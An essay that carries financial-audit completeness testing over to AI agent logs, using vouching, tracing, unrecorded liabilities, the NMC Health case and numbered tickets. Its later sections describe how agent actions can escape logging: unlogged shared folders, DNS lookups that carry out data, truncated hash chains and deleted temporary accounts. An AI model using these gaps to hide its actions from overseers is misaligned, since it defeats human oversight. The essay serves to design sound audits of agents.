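# The completeness assertion in financial auditing and its transfer to AI agent logs

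## Completeness, occurrence and the agent's log

In an audit of financial statements, an outside auditor collects evidence about the figures a company publishes and gives an opinion on whether they present its finances fairly. Auditors use the word occurrence for the claim that everything in a record happened, and completeness for the claim that everything that should be in the record is in it. If a shop enters only half its sales, and all of those are real, its books satisfy occurrence but not completeness.

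An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example to send email, edit files or run programs. Software logs what the agent does, and after an incident that log may be the main evidence available. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) takes occurrence and completeness from the international auditing standards and applies both to agent logs. A company's auditors can start from independent sources, such as confirmations from third parties, and check that the books record what those sources show. Zhao points out that, by default, there is no independent source to check an agent's log against.

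### What management asserts

Companies implicitly claim that their accounts leave nothing out, though they rarely write this in the accounts. A line that reads "Sales: $5,000" implies that the sales took place, that there were no others, and that $5,000 is the right amount. Auditors call such claims management assertions. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of US public companies, and *AS 1105*, its current standard on audit evidence, sorts these assertions into five categories: existence or occurrence, completeness, valuation or allocation, rights and obligations, and presentation and disclosure. Occurrence means that "recorded transactions have occurred during a given period", and existence means that assets and liabilities exist at a given date. Completeness means that the financial statements include all the transactions and accounts they should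 present.

Auditors in many other countries use the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. Its *ISA 315 (Revised 2019)* has one list of assertions for transactions during a period and another for balances at the end of it, and completeness is on both. For transactions, completeness means that "all transactions and events that should have been recorded have been recorded". Occurrence in this version also requires that the event pertain to the company, so a genuine sale by another firm would fail.

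Assertions are different from written representations, the signed letters in which managers confirm particular matters at the auditor's request. The Australian version of ISA 315 distinguishes the two in the AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*. The auditor tests the assertion, and the letter is one piece of evidence about it, provided by the party whose accounts are being tested.

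### Two directions of testing

Suppose a wholesaler makes six deliveries in a week, each worth $1,000, and the driver brings back a signed note for every one. The week's sales ledger has five entries. Four match deliveries, and a sales manager who was short of a target invented the fifth. Nobody entered deliveries 3 and 6.

| Delivery note | Ledger entry | Which test finds the error |
|---|---|---|
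| 1 | A | no error |
| 2 | B | no error |
| 3 | none | tracing |
| 4 | C | no error |
| 5 | D | no error |
| 6 | none | tracing |
| none | E | vouching |

An auditor who is vouching starts from the ledger and looks for the delivery note behind each entry. Four entries have a note and entry E has none, so vouching exposes the invented sale. It cannot reveal deliveries 3 and 6, because no entry leads to them. An auditor who is tracing starts from the notes and looks for the matching entry in the ledger. Notes 3 and 6 have no entry, so tracing reveals the missing records, but it cannot reveal the invented sale because there is no note to start from.

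The PCAOB's *AU Section 326* (1980), a forerunner of AS 1105, sets out this rule for US auditors. To test occurrence, an auditor selects items from the reported figure and searches for evidence of them. To test completeness, the auditor starts from evidence that an item belongs in the figure and checks whether it is there. AS 1105 states more briefly that the relevance of evidence depends partly on whether the procedure tests for overstatement or understatement. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) teaches its exam candidates the same rule using customer orders and dispatch notes. Its guide uses "trace" for a test that begins in the ledger, so a reader cannot tell a test's direction from that verb alone.

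Comparing totals can miss errors that an item-by-item check would find. The ledger has three errors, worth $3,000 in total: two missing sales and one invented sale. Comparing the six notes with the five entries suggests only one missing sale, worth $1,000, because the invented sale offsets one of the missing ones. Auditors find such errors through a reconciliation, which means matching the two records in both directions and explaining every item that appears in only one.

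### Why completeness is the harder claim

Auditors often test a sample. For vouching, they draw it from the ledger, so any invented entry could be selected, but an omitted sale could not, whatever the sample size. Even if an auditor vouched all five entries, the probability of finding delivery 3 would be zero. If the auditor instead drew three of the six delivery notes at random, the chance of including at least one of the two deliveries missing from the ledger would be 80 per cent, because only 4 of the 20 possible samples avoid both.

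A ledger can still balance when a sale is missing. Double-entry bookkeeping records each sale twice, once as income and once as money received or owed, and leaving out the sale omits both entries. Internal consistency has some value as evidence, as the PCAOB's 1980 text allows, but the same text states that "Accounting data alone cannot be considered sufficient support for financial statements".

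Working auditors do make this mistake. In December 2023 ACCA listed common failings from its recent reviews of audit work. Some auditors had drawn their sales samples from ledger reports instead of sales orders or till rolls. Others had treated a small balance as low risk without asking what might be missing from it, though a balance can be small because someone left most of it out. ACCA gave no counts, so the list is evidence that these errors recur but gives little indication of how often.

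Tracing finds only omissions that left a mark in the documents the auditor starts from. If the driver made a seventh delivery for cash and wrote no note, tracing the other six would miss it. When the company produced the documents, the PCAOB expects the auditor to test their accuracy and completeness, or the controls over both. The completeness question therefore applies to the source documents too. It is easier to answer when there is evidence from outside the company. Under AS 1105, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from internal sources alone.

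### Management's word

Under an April 1986 auditing interpretation attached to AU Section 326, which the PCAOB keeps in its archive, management's written representations about completeness "do not constitute sufficient audit evidence to support that assertion". This holds even when the auditor combines them with an assessment of control risk, which is the risk that the company's procedures fail to prevent or catch a misstatement. The representations complement the auditor's other procedures but do not replace any of them. The interpretation treats completeness as a special case because the other four categories of assertion concern items already in the statements, while completeness concerns items that somebody may have improperly excluded.

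The PCAOB has since withdrawn this interpretation for audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2010. The eight standards it adopted on August 5, 2010 superseded AU Section 326, among others (PCAOB, 2010). AS 1105 keeps a more general rule, that asking company personnel does not, by itself, give sufficient evidence for any relevant assertion, but it omits the point about control risk. The interpretation's reasoning still holds, because a manager would sign a representation letter whether they had never heard of delivery 3 or wanted to hide it.

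### What auditors do instead

A substantive test checks the recorded items or amounts themselves. For completeness, the interpretation names two kinds, analytical procedures and tests of details of related populations. A footnote, also in the PCAOB's archive, defines a related population as one other than the balance or class of transactions under audit, in which the auditor would expect to find evidence of whether that balance or class is complete. The driver's notes are a related population for the wholesaler's sales ledger. If a company keeps no delivery notes or sales orders, ACCA suggests identifying its sales from the movement of stock out of the warehouse. Auditors can look for missing machinery in the repairs account, because a new machine wrongly booked as a repair is absent from the asset register but still appears among the repairs. For unpaid debts, auditors look at payments made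 after year-end. These checks fail if whoever left the item out of one record also removed it from the other.

Analytical procedures are coarser. The auditor checks whether figures, including non-financial ones, relate to each other plausibly, and follows up any discrepancies. In the wholesaler's case, six pallets left the warehouse but the ledger has only five sales. This comparison doesn't show which delivery is missing from the ledger. It also suggests that only one is missing when there are two, because one of the five recorded sales is invented.

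Tests of controls check whether the procedure that produces the record works as designed. Suppose the warehouse software is designed to print a loading slip only after it has created a ledger entry. The auditor can try to print a slip without an entry, or watch a morning's loading. Watching gives limited evidence because, as the PCAOB cautions, it covers only the time of the observation, and people may work differently when an auditor is watching. A good result gives the auditor reason to think that an omission would have been difficult, but these tests do not involve searching for omissions.

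The 1986 interpretation nonetheless held that, because of the "unique nature" of completeness, a favourable assessment of control risk could be an effective source of evidence. Auditors might struggle to do without such an assessment when revenue arrives mostly in cash, as at a casino or some charities. AU Section 326 came to include a similar allowance for companies whose significant information is electronic, as agent logs are from the start, because substantive tests alone may not reduce the risk enough.

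### How an agent's run becomes a log

The language model inside an agent produces only text. A second piece of software, the harness, turns that text into action. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, define the harness as the code that calls tools on the model's behalf and also writes down what happened during a run. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* (2026) has a similar description, in which the harness executes the tool and feeds the result back to the model. One turn of a run goes roughly like this:

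1. The harness sends the model the task, a list of the available tools and the conversation so far.
2. The model proposes an action by naming a tool and its arguments, for instance an email tool with a recipient and an attachment.
3. The harness reads the proposal and calls the tool. It may first ask a person to confirm, or it may refuse the call.
4. The tool acts, and the email leaves.
5. The tool returns a result. The harness writes an entry and passes the result to the model, which proposes its next action.

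The messages, tool calls and tool results that build up this way make up the agent log. Entries can be detailed. In a teaching example that Zhao constructed, the entry for one email holds an identifier, the agent's version, the user's account, the tool, the recipient, a fingerprint of the attachment, the permission to send the email and the time.

An auditor can vouch the agent's entry for the email by looking for the delivery in the mail server's log, or trace the delivery from the server's log to the agent's entry. Both tests require a mail server log that the auditor can access. With the agent log alone, the auditor has only an account written by the program that made the calls. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer of the log in every one. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the software that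 ran the agent, and the other three kept only an append-only log written by that software. A language model made these judgements by reading the source code and quoting file and line. A model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework with an independently checkable record, but the study's human annotators did not re-judge this property. An auditor who accepts such a log as proof of its own completeness is doing much what the 1986 interpretation ruled out, with the harness in place of management.

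Even a harness that never drops an entry records actions only at certain points. These points form the log boundary, and an action that crosses none of them leaves no entry. Suppose the agent writes a small program and asks the harness to run it, and the program contacts forty websites. A harness that records tool calls will log one call. The forty requests happen inside the tool, so they don't appear in the log unless the program prints them. The log is then a complete record of tool calls but not of the agent's contacts with the outside world. Financial reporting rules determine what a company's books should contain, but the operator of an agent has to state what its log should contain before anyone can test whether the log is complete.

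Integrity is a separate property. It means that nobody has changed the entries since the harness wrote them. A common safeguard is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a short fingerprint of the one before, so a later edit to an entry no longer matches the fingerprint in the next. A hash chain cannot reveal events that nobody recorded, and Zhao proves formally that signatures and chains over the audited party's own entries cannot establish completeness. If the wholesaler sealed its ledger on Friday night, the seal would still verify years later, even though the ledger includes the invented sale and omits deliveries 3 and 6.

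## The search for unrecorded liabilities

A company can make itself look healthier by leaving debts out of its accounts. Auditors routinely test for this with a procedure called the search for unrecorded liabilities. A company usually has to pay its debts eventually, so the auditor looks at payments made after year-end and identifies which ones settled debts that already existed at that date.

Some auditors run this test in the wrong direction. ACCA's December 2023 list of failings includes checking recorded debts against suppliers' invoices instead of reviewing the payments and purchase invoices that came after year-end.

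### The test step by step

Suppose the wholesaler's financial year ends on 31 December and its ledger lists $52,000 of debts to suppliers on that date. An auditor who arrives in early March could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a period after year-end. January and February will do, because most suppliers expect payment within a month or two.
2. Select payments and unpaid invoices from that period. Here the auditor takes everything over $1,000, a threshold that depends on materiality (how large an error would have to be to matter to someone reading the accounts).
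3. Find the invoice for each item, and the goods-received note that warehouse staff signed when the delivery arrived. For a service, a job sheet or meter reading serves the same purpose.
4. Decide which year the debt belongs to. Auditors call this question cut-off. A debt arises when the goods arrive or the supplier does the work, whatever the dates of the invoice and the payment.
5. Look in the year-end ledger for every debt that belongs to the old year.
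6. Add up the ones that are missing.

In this case the selection has four payments and one unpaid invoice.

| Item | Amount | Evidence | Debt at 31 December | In the ledger | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging, paid 8 January | $9,000 | Arrived 18 December | $9,000 | $9,000 | $0 |
| Coffee, paid 15 January | $6,500 | Arrived 29 December; invoice of 5 January | $6,500 | $0 | $6,500 |
| Pallets, paid 22 January | $4,000 | Arrived 9 January | $0 | $0 | $0 |
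| Electricity, paid 5 February | $3,000 | Bill for December and January | $1,500 | $0 | $1,500 |
| Forklift repair, unpaid | $5,000 | Repair on 28 December; invoice of 12 February | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |

The omissions come to $13,000. The ledger should have listed at least $65,000, so it understated the company's debts by a fifth.

The coffee invoice could cause a typical cut-off error. The supplier wrote it in January, so a bookkeeper who enters invoices by date would record the debt in the new year, although the coffee was already in the warehouse on 31 December. The payment for the pallets looks much the same on the bank statement, but the pallets arrived in January, so that debt doesn't belong in the old year's ledger.

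The true shortfall could be larger than $13,000. The auditor looked only at items over $1,000, and under the PCAOB's AS 1105, auditors may not project results from items chosen this way to the rest of the population. The test would also miss money owed to a supplier who sends no bill until April.

The auditor should take the payments from bank statements, not the company's cash book, because whoever hid a debt could also have left its payment out of the cash book. Ideally the bank sends the statements straight to the auditor, since AS 1105 treats evidence the auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence that comes through someone else. If the company passes on an electronic bank statement, the auditor has to find out how the company received and stored it, and then test either the statement for changes made by the company or the controls that should prevent such changes.

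### Asking the suppliers

Later payments and invoices won't reveal a debt that the company has neither paid nor been invoiced for. Auditors can look for such debts by taking the receiving reports (also called goods-received notes) from the last days of December and tracing each delivery to the ledger. They would find the missing coffee through the note of 29 December, even if the supplier had not yet sent a bill.

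Suppliers also send statements, which list the invoices that their own books show a customer has yet to pay. Suppose the packaging supplier's December statement comes to $14,000, but the wholesaler's ledger shows only $9,000 owed. A payment of $2,000 that the wholesaler sent on 30 December and the supplier received on 3 January explains part of the gap. The other $3,000 is an invoice that got lost in the post, which brings the omissions to $16,000. The lost invoice was never in the wholesaler's files, so the auditor could not have selected it there.

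An auditor can also write to suppliers and ask how much the company owes them. A written reply sent directly from the supplier to the auditor is called a confirmation. When auditors write to customers who owe the company money, they often pick the largest balances, because the main worry is that the company has invented or inflated them. With suppliers, the main worry is that the company has left out a debt, which would make the supplier's balance smaller, or zero if that was the only debt outstanding. So a supplier who sold the wholesaler $200,000 of goods during the year and has a zero balance at year-end is a good choice. Leaving the amount blank on the request also helps, since a supplier who sees a figure may just agree with it.

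Auditors can send confirmation requests only to parties they know about, so a supplier or bank that appears nowhere in the company's records won't get a letter. ACCA offers a partial remedy for bank accounts. If a bank's letter is unavailable, the auditor can watch the client log into online banking and check for accounts that nobody mentioned.

### Why omitted debts tend to surface

All these tests depend on the creditor, who keeps separate books and wants the money. If the company pays an omitted debt, the payment goes through its bank account. If it doesn't pay, the creditor sends a reminder and eventually a lawyer's letter. A debt can stay hidden only if the creditor forgets it, agrees to keep quiet or has no reason to ask yet.

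That last possibility matters more for loans than for deliveries of coffee. A bank that lends for five years may want only interest until the loan is due, and as long as the interest arrives on time, it has little reason to check whether the borrower has reported the loan. Guarantees are even harder to detect, because a company that promises to repay somebody else's loan pays nothing unless that borrower defaults, so there may be no payment for an auditor to find.

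### The hidden borrowing at NMC Health

NMC Health ran the largest private healthcare business in the United Arab Emirates. It listed in London in 2012 and in 2017 joined the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the London market. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates that market, and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2023) on NMC compares the debts that the company reported with those that investigators later identified. These are the figures for 31 December 2018, in millions of dollars and rounded:

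| Type of debt | Reported | Identified | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term loans | 1,041 | 3,709 | 2,669 |
| Short-term borrowing | 169 | 1,414 | 1,245 |
| Convertible bond and sukuk (an Islamic equivalent of a bond) | 783 | 783 | 0 |
| Total | 1,993 | 5,907 | 3,914 |

Six months later NMC reported $2.1 billion of debt, but the real figure was about $6.2 billion. The bond and the sukuk were the only items it reported in full. The FCA doesn't explain why, but companies usually sell such securities to many investors and announce the sale, so these would have been much harder to hide than a private loan.

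NMC's treasury staff kept spreadsheets that labelled each debt "Showing" or "Non-Showing", and the company published only the "Showing" debts. In February 2019 it sent its auditors a breakdown of its figures that omitted the "Non-Showing" debts, so vouching the loans in that breakdown could not have revealed the others.

The debt came to light because of an outsider. On 17 December 2019 Muddy Waters, an investment firm that had bet on a fall in NMC's share price, published a report questioning the company's assets, cash, profits and debts. The firm had no access to NMC's financial records, according to court submissions quoted in *Auditor EY sued for $2.6 billion in damages by UAE's NMC Health* (Tahir, 2025). It pointed to two loans, of $105 million and $80 million, a small part of the missing debt. NMC called the allegations false but commissioned a review, which it said would confirm its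 figures.

The reviewers tried to reconcile NMC's bank statements with its ledger, and on 26 February 2020 the company announced that the two did not match. The review also found that NMC had guaranteed $335 million of borrowing by businesses belonging to its founder, B.R. Shetty, and a former vice-chairman. Free Malaysia Today's *Hospital chain’s US$2.7 bil hidden debt tips it into full-blown scandal* (2020) reported that the board had not known about the guarantees. On 10 March NMC announced over $2.7 billion of further debt that nobody had disclosed to the board, and two weeks later it put the total at about $6.6 billion. On 9 April the High Court in London appointed administrators, who run an insolvent company for its creditors.

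### The evidence available to NMC's auditor

EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, had audited NMC since 2012. The administrators sued EY for about £2 billion, arguing that it had negligently missed the borrowing for seven years. EY denied negligence. Much of the public information about the audits comes from this case, and most of it is allegation.

The FCA found that NMC was making repayments on its unreported debts as well as its reported ones, so an auditor with genuine bank statements for January 2019 could have looked for payments to lenders missing from the company's breakdown. But Scottish Financial News' *Regulator found ‘extremely serious’ failings in EY’s NMC audit* reports the administrators' allegation that EY failed to control its communication with NMC's banks and so let executives manipulate "a large proportion" of financial statements before EY relied on them. If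 the allegation is right, EY lost the main advantage of asking a bank, which is that the answer doesn't pass through the company.

EY did come across some outside evidence. *EY warned NMC Health over bank account inconsistencies* (Bumfrey, 2020), a reposted Financial Times story, describes a check of NMC's bank balances a year before the collapse. EY at first feared NMC had omitted loans and overdrafts worth almost $272 million, but its review found that the lender, Bank of Baroda, had confused NMC's accounts with Shetty's. Separately, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates UK auditors, provisionally found that EY had ignored a "very significant inconsistency" between NMC's reported debts and a creditor's statement. Scottish Financial News reported that EY said it had "comprehensively challenged" the findings.

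EY may not have needed outside evidence to find the hidden transactions. The administrators say the transactions were in NMC's general ledgers, the internal books that should feed into the published accounts, and that EY never obtained those ledgers in seven years. Tahir reports an allegation that NMC staff warned EY that looking at the ledger system could crash it, and that EY accepted this. Citing the closing submissions, the International Accounting Bulletin reported that one of EY's lead auditors was sceptical of these technical obstacles in a 2018 email. I think the ledgers are the administrators' strongest point, because finding the transactions there would have taken no detective work.

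EY answered that it was itself a target of the fraud. Its lawyers argued that everyone it could realistically have asked about NMC's finances was taking part in the deception. An EY spokesperson said that more than eighty key people were involved, according to City AM's *EY accused of missing ‘red flag’ in NMC collapse*. EY also argued that a separate firm, EY Middle East, had done the local audit work, and that its own role was to plan, supervise and review that work.

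The trial began in May 2025, but the parties settled in February 2026 while the judge was still preparing her ruling, so no court has decided who was right. NMC received £105.5 million, and EY admitted no liability, according to City AM's *EY coughs up over £100m to settle NMC Health court conflict*. Bubb Humfryes (2026), in *NMC Health v EY*, takes the low figure as a sign that EY's arguments had serious merit, but adds that nobody will ever know. The settlement is weak evidence about the quality of the audits because settlements also reflect the cost and risk of continuing a case. It also leaves open how sophisticated a fraud has to be before an auditor is not liable for missing it.

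### When the creditor stays quiet

The lenders had their own records of the hidden loans and an interest in being repaid, yet the borrowing remained undisclosed for years. The simplest explanation is that NMC kept paying them. A bank that had lent $105 million would also have struggled to tell whether a published total of $1.99 billion included its loan. Bubb Humfryes suggests that the banks were arguably better placed to investigate NMC when lending to it than EY was when auditing it.

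The administrators accused a creditor, the same Bank of Baroda that featured in EY's check, of arranging deposits and overdrafts in a way that helped NMC conceal its debts. *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank PJSC v Prasanth Manghat* (Patten, 2024), a procedural judgment, summarises these allegations without ruling on them. In July 2026 the bank agreed to pay $600 million to settle, without admitting wrongdoing, according to Bar & Bench's *Bank of Baroda pays $600 million to settle NMC Health fraud litigation*. The trial of the claims against Shetty and NMC's former chief executive, Prasanth Manghat, continued until 3 July 2026, when it ended with judgment reserved, according to Fountain Court's *NMC claim against Bank of Baroda settles during trial in ADGM* (2026). Shetty has denied wrongdoing, as Tobin (2025) noted in *EY Negligently Missed Huge Fraud at Collapsed Hospital Operator*.

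If the allegations against the bank are true, a confirmation from it would have been weak evidence no matter how carefully the auditor handled the letter, because a bank that takes part in what the company's management is hiding is not independent of management.

### A review of later effects for agents

The operator of an AI agent could adapt the search for unrecorded liabilities to the agent's log. A reviewer would wait a while after a run, collect the changes that have appeared in places the agent could reach, and trace each one back to a log entry.

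Suppose an agent spends an hour tidying a customer database, from 10:00 to 11:00 on 3 March, with access to the company's cloud account. A month later the reviewer collects five items:

- A file that changed at 10:12. The log has an entry for the edit.
- A new user account from 10:25. There is no entry.
- A scheduled job from 10:40, which emails customers every second Monday. There is no entry.
- The cloud provider's invoice for a server that started at 10:50. The log has an entry for starting it.
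- A complaint from a customer about an unwanted email of 16 March. There is no entry.

The log is missing two actions, the new account and the scheduled job. The complaint leads back to the scheduled job, so the reviewer does not count it as a third omission. The email went out almost two weeks after the run, but the job that sent it was created on 3 March. This is the cut-off problem again, so the reviewer has to date the action that caused the effect, much as the auditor dated the coffee by its delivery rather than its invoice.

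The reviewer also has to establish who was responsible. A supplier's invoice normally has the customer's name on it, but this agent, another agent or an employee with the same password could have created a new user account. Giving each agent its own credentials would make this easier to establish. If the agent created the account through a program it ran, the operator's log boundary determines whether the missing entry counts as an omission.

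Of the five items, the provider's invoice is the closest to a creditor's claim. The provider measures the use of its servers, keeps its own records and wants to be paid. The invoice is less precise when it gives a whole month's use as one figure, and it doesn't help when the company pays a flat fee. People harmed by an agent also have a reason to come forward. After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a victim's report led back to AI agents. But a customer who gets one odd email may delete it without reporting it.

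Nobody has a comparable interest in the files, accounts and scheduled jobs. They remain until someone removes them, and the agent itself may have permission to do that. If an agent creates an account, uses it and deletes it within the hour, a reviewer will find nothing a month later unless the system that manages accounts keeps its own history. Checking sooner would catch more of these temporary changes but miss effects that take weeks to appear, so it would make sense to check just after the run and again later.

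Some actions, most importantly reading, leave no later effect even if nobody cleans up. If the agent opens a file of medical records, the file doesn't change. Some computers record when a file was last opened, but not by whom, and the next person to open it can overwrite that time. Searching a database or trying a password that doesn't work also leaves no later effect. Copying data to an outside server does have an effect, but on a machine that the reviewer probably can't inspect.

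Auditors can usually count on a creditor to ask for the money owed. No one makes such a request when an agent reads a file, and the person whose records it opened may never find out. To test whether the log includes every file the agent read, the reviewer would need a record that the storage system made at the time. Auditors have a similar difficulty with cash sales, because a customer who has paid has no reason to come back.

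## Cash takings and numbered tickets

If a cashier at a museum door pockets a visitor's $10 entrance fee, neither the museum nor anyone else has a record of the sale, so an auditor has nothing to trace.

The 1986 interpretation, the PCAOB's *The Auditor's Consideration of the Completeness Assertion*, singled out casinos and some charities for this reason, and the arithmetic of audit risk shows why their auditors lean on controls. Audit risk is the chance that an auditor approves accounts containing a material error, and textbooks write it as a product:

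audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that the error would arise if there were no controls, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own tests miss it. Suppose the museum's takings have a 50 per cent inherent risk of a material omission, and the auditor's tests would miss it 40 per cent of the time. An auditor who does not rely on controls has to set control risk at 100 per cent, so audit risk is 0.5 × 1 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. If the controls would let through only a quarter of such omissions, control risk is 25 per cent and audit risk falls to 5 per cent.

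Auditors rarely have real probabilities to put into the formula, but it explains why they treat cash differently. With unpaid suppliers, an auditor can reduce detection risk by examining more payments. Cash taken at the museum door leaves few documents to examine, so the auditor has to look for evidence that control risk is low.

### Controls over cash

At a casino table, the dealer pushes banknotes through a slot into a locked drop box and has no key to it. Two or more people from another department open the box, count the money together and sign for the total. Somebody else enters the total in the books. A member of the counting team would need a colleague's help to steal from the box. A dealer could still take a note before it reached the slot, which is one reason casinos put cameras over their tables.

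A cash register also protects against a dishonest cashier by showing the price to the customer, printing a receipt and adding the sale to a running total that the cashier cannot reset. These controls work only if the cashier rings up the sale. Some shops offer a free purchase to any customer who doesn't get a receipt, which gives customers a reason to watch for unrecorded sales.

Managers can also compare the takings with something that changes with every sale. If the museum café used 90 paper cups on Saturday but rang up 80 coffees, somebody should look into the other ten. They may have been spills or free drinks for staff. The comparison is better evidence when the person who counts the cups doesn't handle the money.

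An auditor can test these controls by checking who holds the keys, recounting a box or following a small purchase through to the day's total.

### The missing tickets

Prenumbered tickets let an auditor check for missing sales without any record from the customers. The printer numbers the tickets before the museum receives them, so the cashier can't choose which numbers to use.

Suppose the cashier starts Saturday with ticket 1001 at the front of the roll. By closing time the next unsold ticket is 1201, so 200 tickets, numbered 1001 to 1200, have left the roll. The sales sheet has only 198 entries at $10 each, and the cash box contains $1,980. The cash matches the sheet, so counting the money doesn't reveal the gap. An auditor who checks the ticket numbers on the sheet finds that 1057 and 1133 are missing.

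Each gap needs an explanation. The cashier tore ticket 1057 by accident and kept the pieces, so the auditor can account for it. Nobody can produce ticket 1133. The cashier may have sold it and kept the $10, or may have dropped it.

The sequence check depends on knowing where the sequence ends. If the cashier had left tickets 1196 to 1200 off the sales sheet, the sheet would have ended at 1195 with no gap. The auditor can find those five omissions only by checking the roll, or a record of the next unsold number made by someone other than the cashier. The museum also needs to know how many rolls it bought, because a cashier with a private roll could sell a second set of tickets.

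But a sequence check cannot reveal a customer admitted without a ticket. Suppose the cashier took $10 from each of twelve visitors, let them in without tickets, and kept the money. The museum would have lost another $120, but the auditor would find the same two gaps as before because no ticket numbers were used for these visitors.

A turnstile could expose the difference. Suppose it counted 215 entries, four of them by staff. That leaves 211 visitors but only 198 recorded sales, a shortfall of thirteen. One of the thirteen may have had ticket 1133, and the other twelve had no ticket. The count doesn't identify them. It would be too high if some visitors went out for lunch and came back, and too low if the cashier let people in through a side door.

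### A gateway that numbers every action

Some agent actions, such as reading a file, leave no later effect. An operator can record them by building a gateway, a component outside the agent that its actions are meant to pass through. The gateway logs each action and gives it the next number in a sequence. Dai and colleagues, for example, confined agents to one logged exit in an experiment.

If the gateway sends an email and then crashes before writing the log entry, the log omits an email that was sent. If it writes the entry first and crashes before sending, the log includes an email that was never sent. The second error is easier to find because the reviewer has an entry to investigate. It is therefore sensible for the gateway to write a numbered entry, carry out the action and then add the result under the same number, so that the reviewer can look into any entry without a result.

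If the log has entries 1 to 412 except for 97, somebody deleted entry 97 or the gateway failed to save it. As with the roll of tickets, the reviewer also needs to get the last number from a source outside the log, because a person who deleted entries 401 to 412 would leave an unbroken sequence ending at 400.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, measured a version of this problem by deleting one randomly chosen record from a hash chain in each of 2,000 trials. The chain alone exposed 88.2 per cent of the deletions. It missed deletions at the end of the chain, because no later record pointed to the one removed. Adding a regular signed statement of the chain's latest fingerprint raised the figure to 100 per cent.

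The 88.2 per cent detection rate depends heavily on the length of the logs. A random deletion from a log of n records removes the last one with probability 1/n, so a miss rate of 11.8 per cent would fit logs of eight or nine records each. With 1,000 records, the same test would miss only about one deletion in a thousand. But someone who wanted to hide an agent's latest actions would cut off the end of the log, which the chain alone would never expose.

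An action that bypasses the gateway gets no number and no place in the chain, like the visitor who walks in without a ticket.

### Anderson's three conditions

In computer security, a reference monitor stands between programs and the files or devices they use, and checks every attempt at access. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, set out the classic conditions for one. The monitor must check every attempt, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test thoroughly. Anderson was concerned with access to data, but a gateway whose log is meant to be complete must meet the same conditions.

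A reviewer can turn each of them into a test:

- Always invoked: attempt a permitted, harmless action by each route out of the agent's environment, and look for the matching entry in the gateway's log.
- Protected from tampering: inspect the network and credential configuration. The agent should not be able to change the firewall, stop the gateway or edit its log. It should also hold no password that works without the gateway.
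- Small enough to verify: read the gateway's code and list every route out of the environment. If the reviewer cannot finish either job, the operator hasn't met this condition.

The reviewer has to list the routes first, because the other tests depend on that list. The list should start from the environment's network connections, shared disks, stored passwords, installed programs and links to other agents. Copying the routes from the gateway's own settings would repeat the mistake of an auditor who looks for missing sales in the sales ledger.

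Suppose the agent runs on a company server and the reviewer finds five routes:

| Route | Configuration | Harmless attempt | Outcome | Gateway entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web request | Must use the gateway | Fetch a test page | Page arrives | 413 |
| Email | Only the gateway has the password | Write to a test mailbox | Email arrives | 414 |
| Direct connection | Firewall blocks it | Contact the company's test server | No connection | none |
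| Domain name lookup | Goes to a separate name server | Look up a made-up name in the company's domain | Query arrives | none |
| Shared folder | Agent can write to it directly | Create an empty file | File appears | none |

The gateway logged the web request and the email. The firewall blocked the direct connection, so it needs no entry unless the operator also wants to log failed attempts. The name lookup and the shared folder are gaps in the log, because data left the agent's environment through both without an entry. An agent could put a customer's account number into the name it looks up, and whoever ran the server for that domain would receive it.

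The inspection and the attempts can each reveal problems that the other misses. Reading the firewall's rules might reveal a permitted connection that the reviewer didn't think to try, while an attempt might get through because the firewall never loaded the rules. The number of attempts matters too, because a single attempt gives little assurance about a gateway that loses an entry only occasionally. More attempts won't test a sixth route that the reviewer failed to list.

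### "Complete by construction"

Tallam argues that completeness should come from a system's design rather than from developers' diligence. In ordinary logging, each piece of code writes an entry only if a developer added an instruction to do so, so one forgotten instruction can leave a gap. In the proposed architecture, every action must go through a decision, and every decision produces a record.

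The architecture has five parts, called planes. The reasoning plane decides whether an action is allowed, based on the agent's plan, what it has already done and whose authority it is using. It sends instructions to the other four planes, which cover the network, identities and passwords, the machine running the agent, and the data. These four use equipment companies already have, such as firewalls and login systems. The reasoning plane opens a record before the others act, and each of them adds to it whether it carried out its instruction.

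Tallam wants the reasoning plane to be present at seven points in an agent's work:

1. forming a plan
2. retrieving information
3. choosing a tool
4. writing the tool's arguments
5. carrying out the action
6. receiving the result
7. sealing the record

The system should not proceed with an action if any plane whose confirmation it must wait for reports a failure. This is the strongest part of the case for completeness by construction. A turnstile that opens only for a numbered ticket is better than a cashier who promises to issue one. Similarly, a system that cannot act without first opening a record removes many of the ordinary ways to lose an entry.

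The guarantee applies only to actions that reach the reasoning plane. An agent that writes to a shared folder without asking for a decision produces no record of that write, even if the records of all its other decisions are in perfect order. The claim that the log is complete therefore depends on the list of routes being complete, which the gateway's records cannot prove.

Tallam acknowledges much of this dependence. The architecture needs the software running the agent to provide a connection at each of the seven points. According to Tallam, such software always provides one where the agent calls a tool, but few systems provide one where it forms a plan. A company that adopts only part of the architecture would get complete evidence "for the points it mediates". This claim is more modest and more defensible than completeness by construction.

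The proposed measure of coverage has a related weakness because it counts stages in the agent's work rather than routes out of its environment. It is the share of the seven points at which the reasoning plane can step in, so a system connected only where the agent calls a tool scores one out of seven. But a system could score seven out of seven and still have an unlogged shared folder, so a reviewer would need figures for both stages and routes.

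Tallam also tested whether investigators could work from partial records. In 1,000 simulated workflows, the method always produced an account that allowed for everything the agent had done, even with some records removed. The test started from a full set of records, so it assumed the completeness that a reviewer of a real agent would need to establish. It also simulated the agent and the four planes that carry out decisions, so the results give no evidence about whether a real agent could get around the reasoning plane. Tallam leaves an evaluation of a full system to later work.

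### Where the gateway stands

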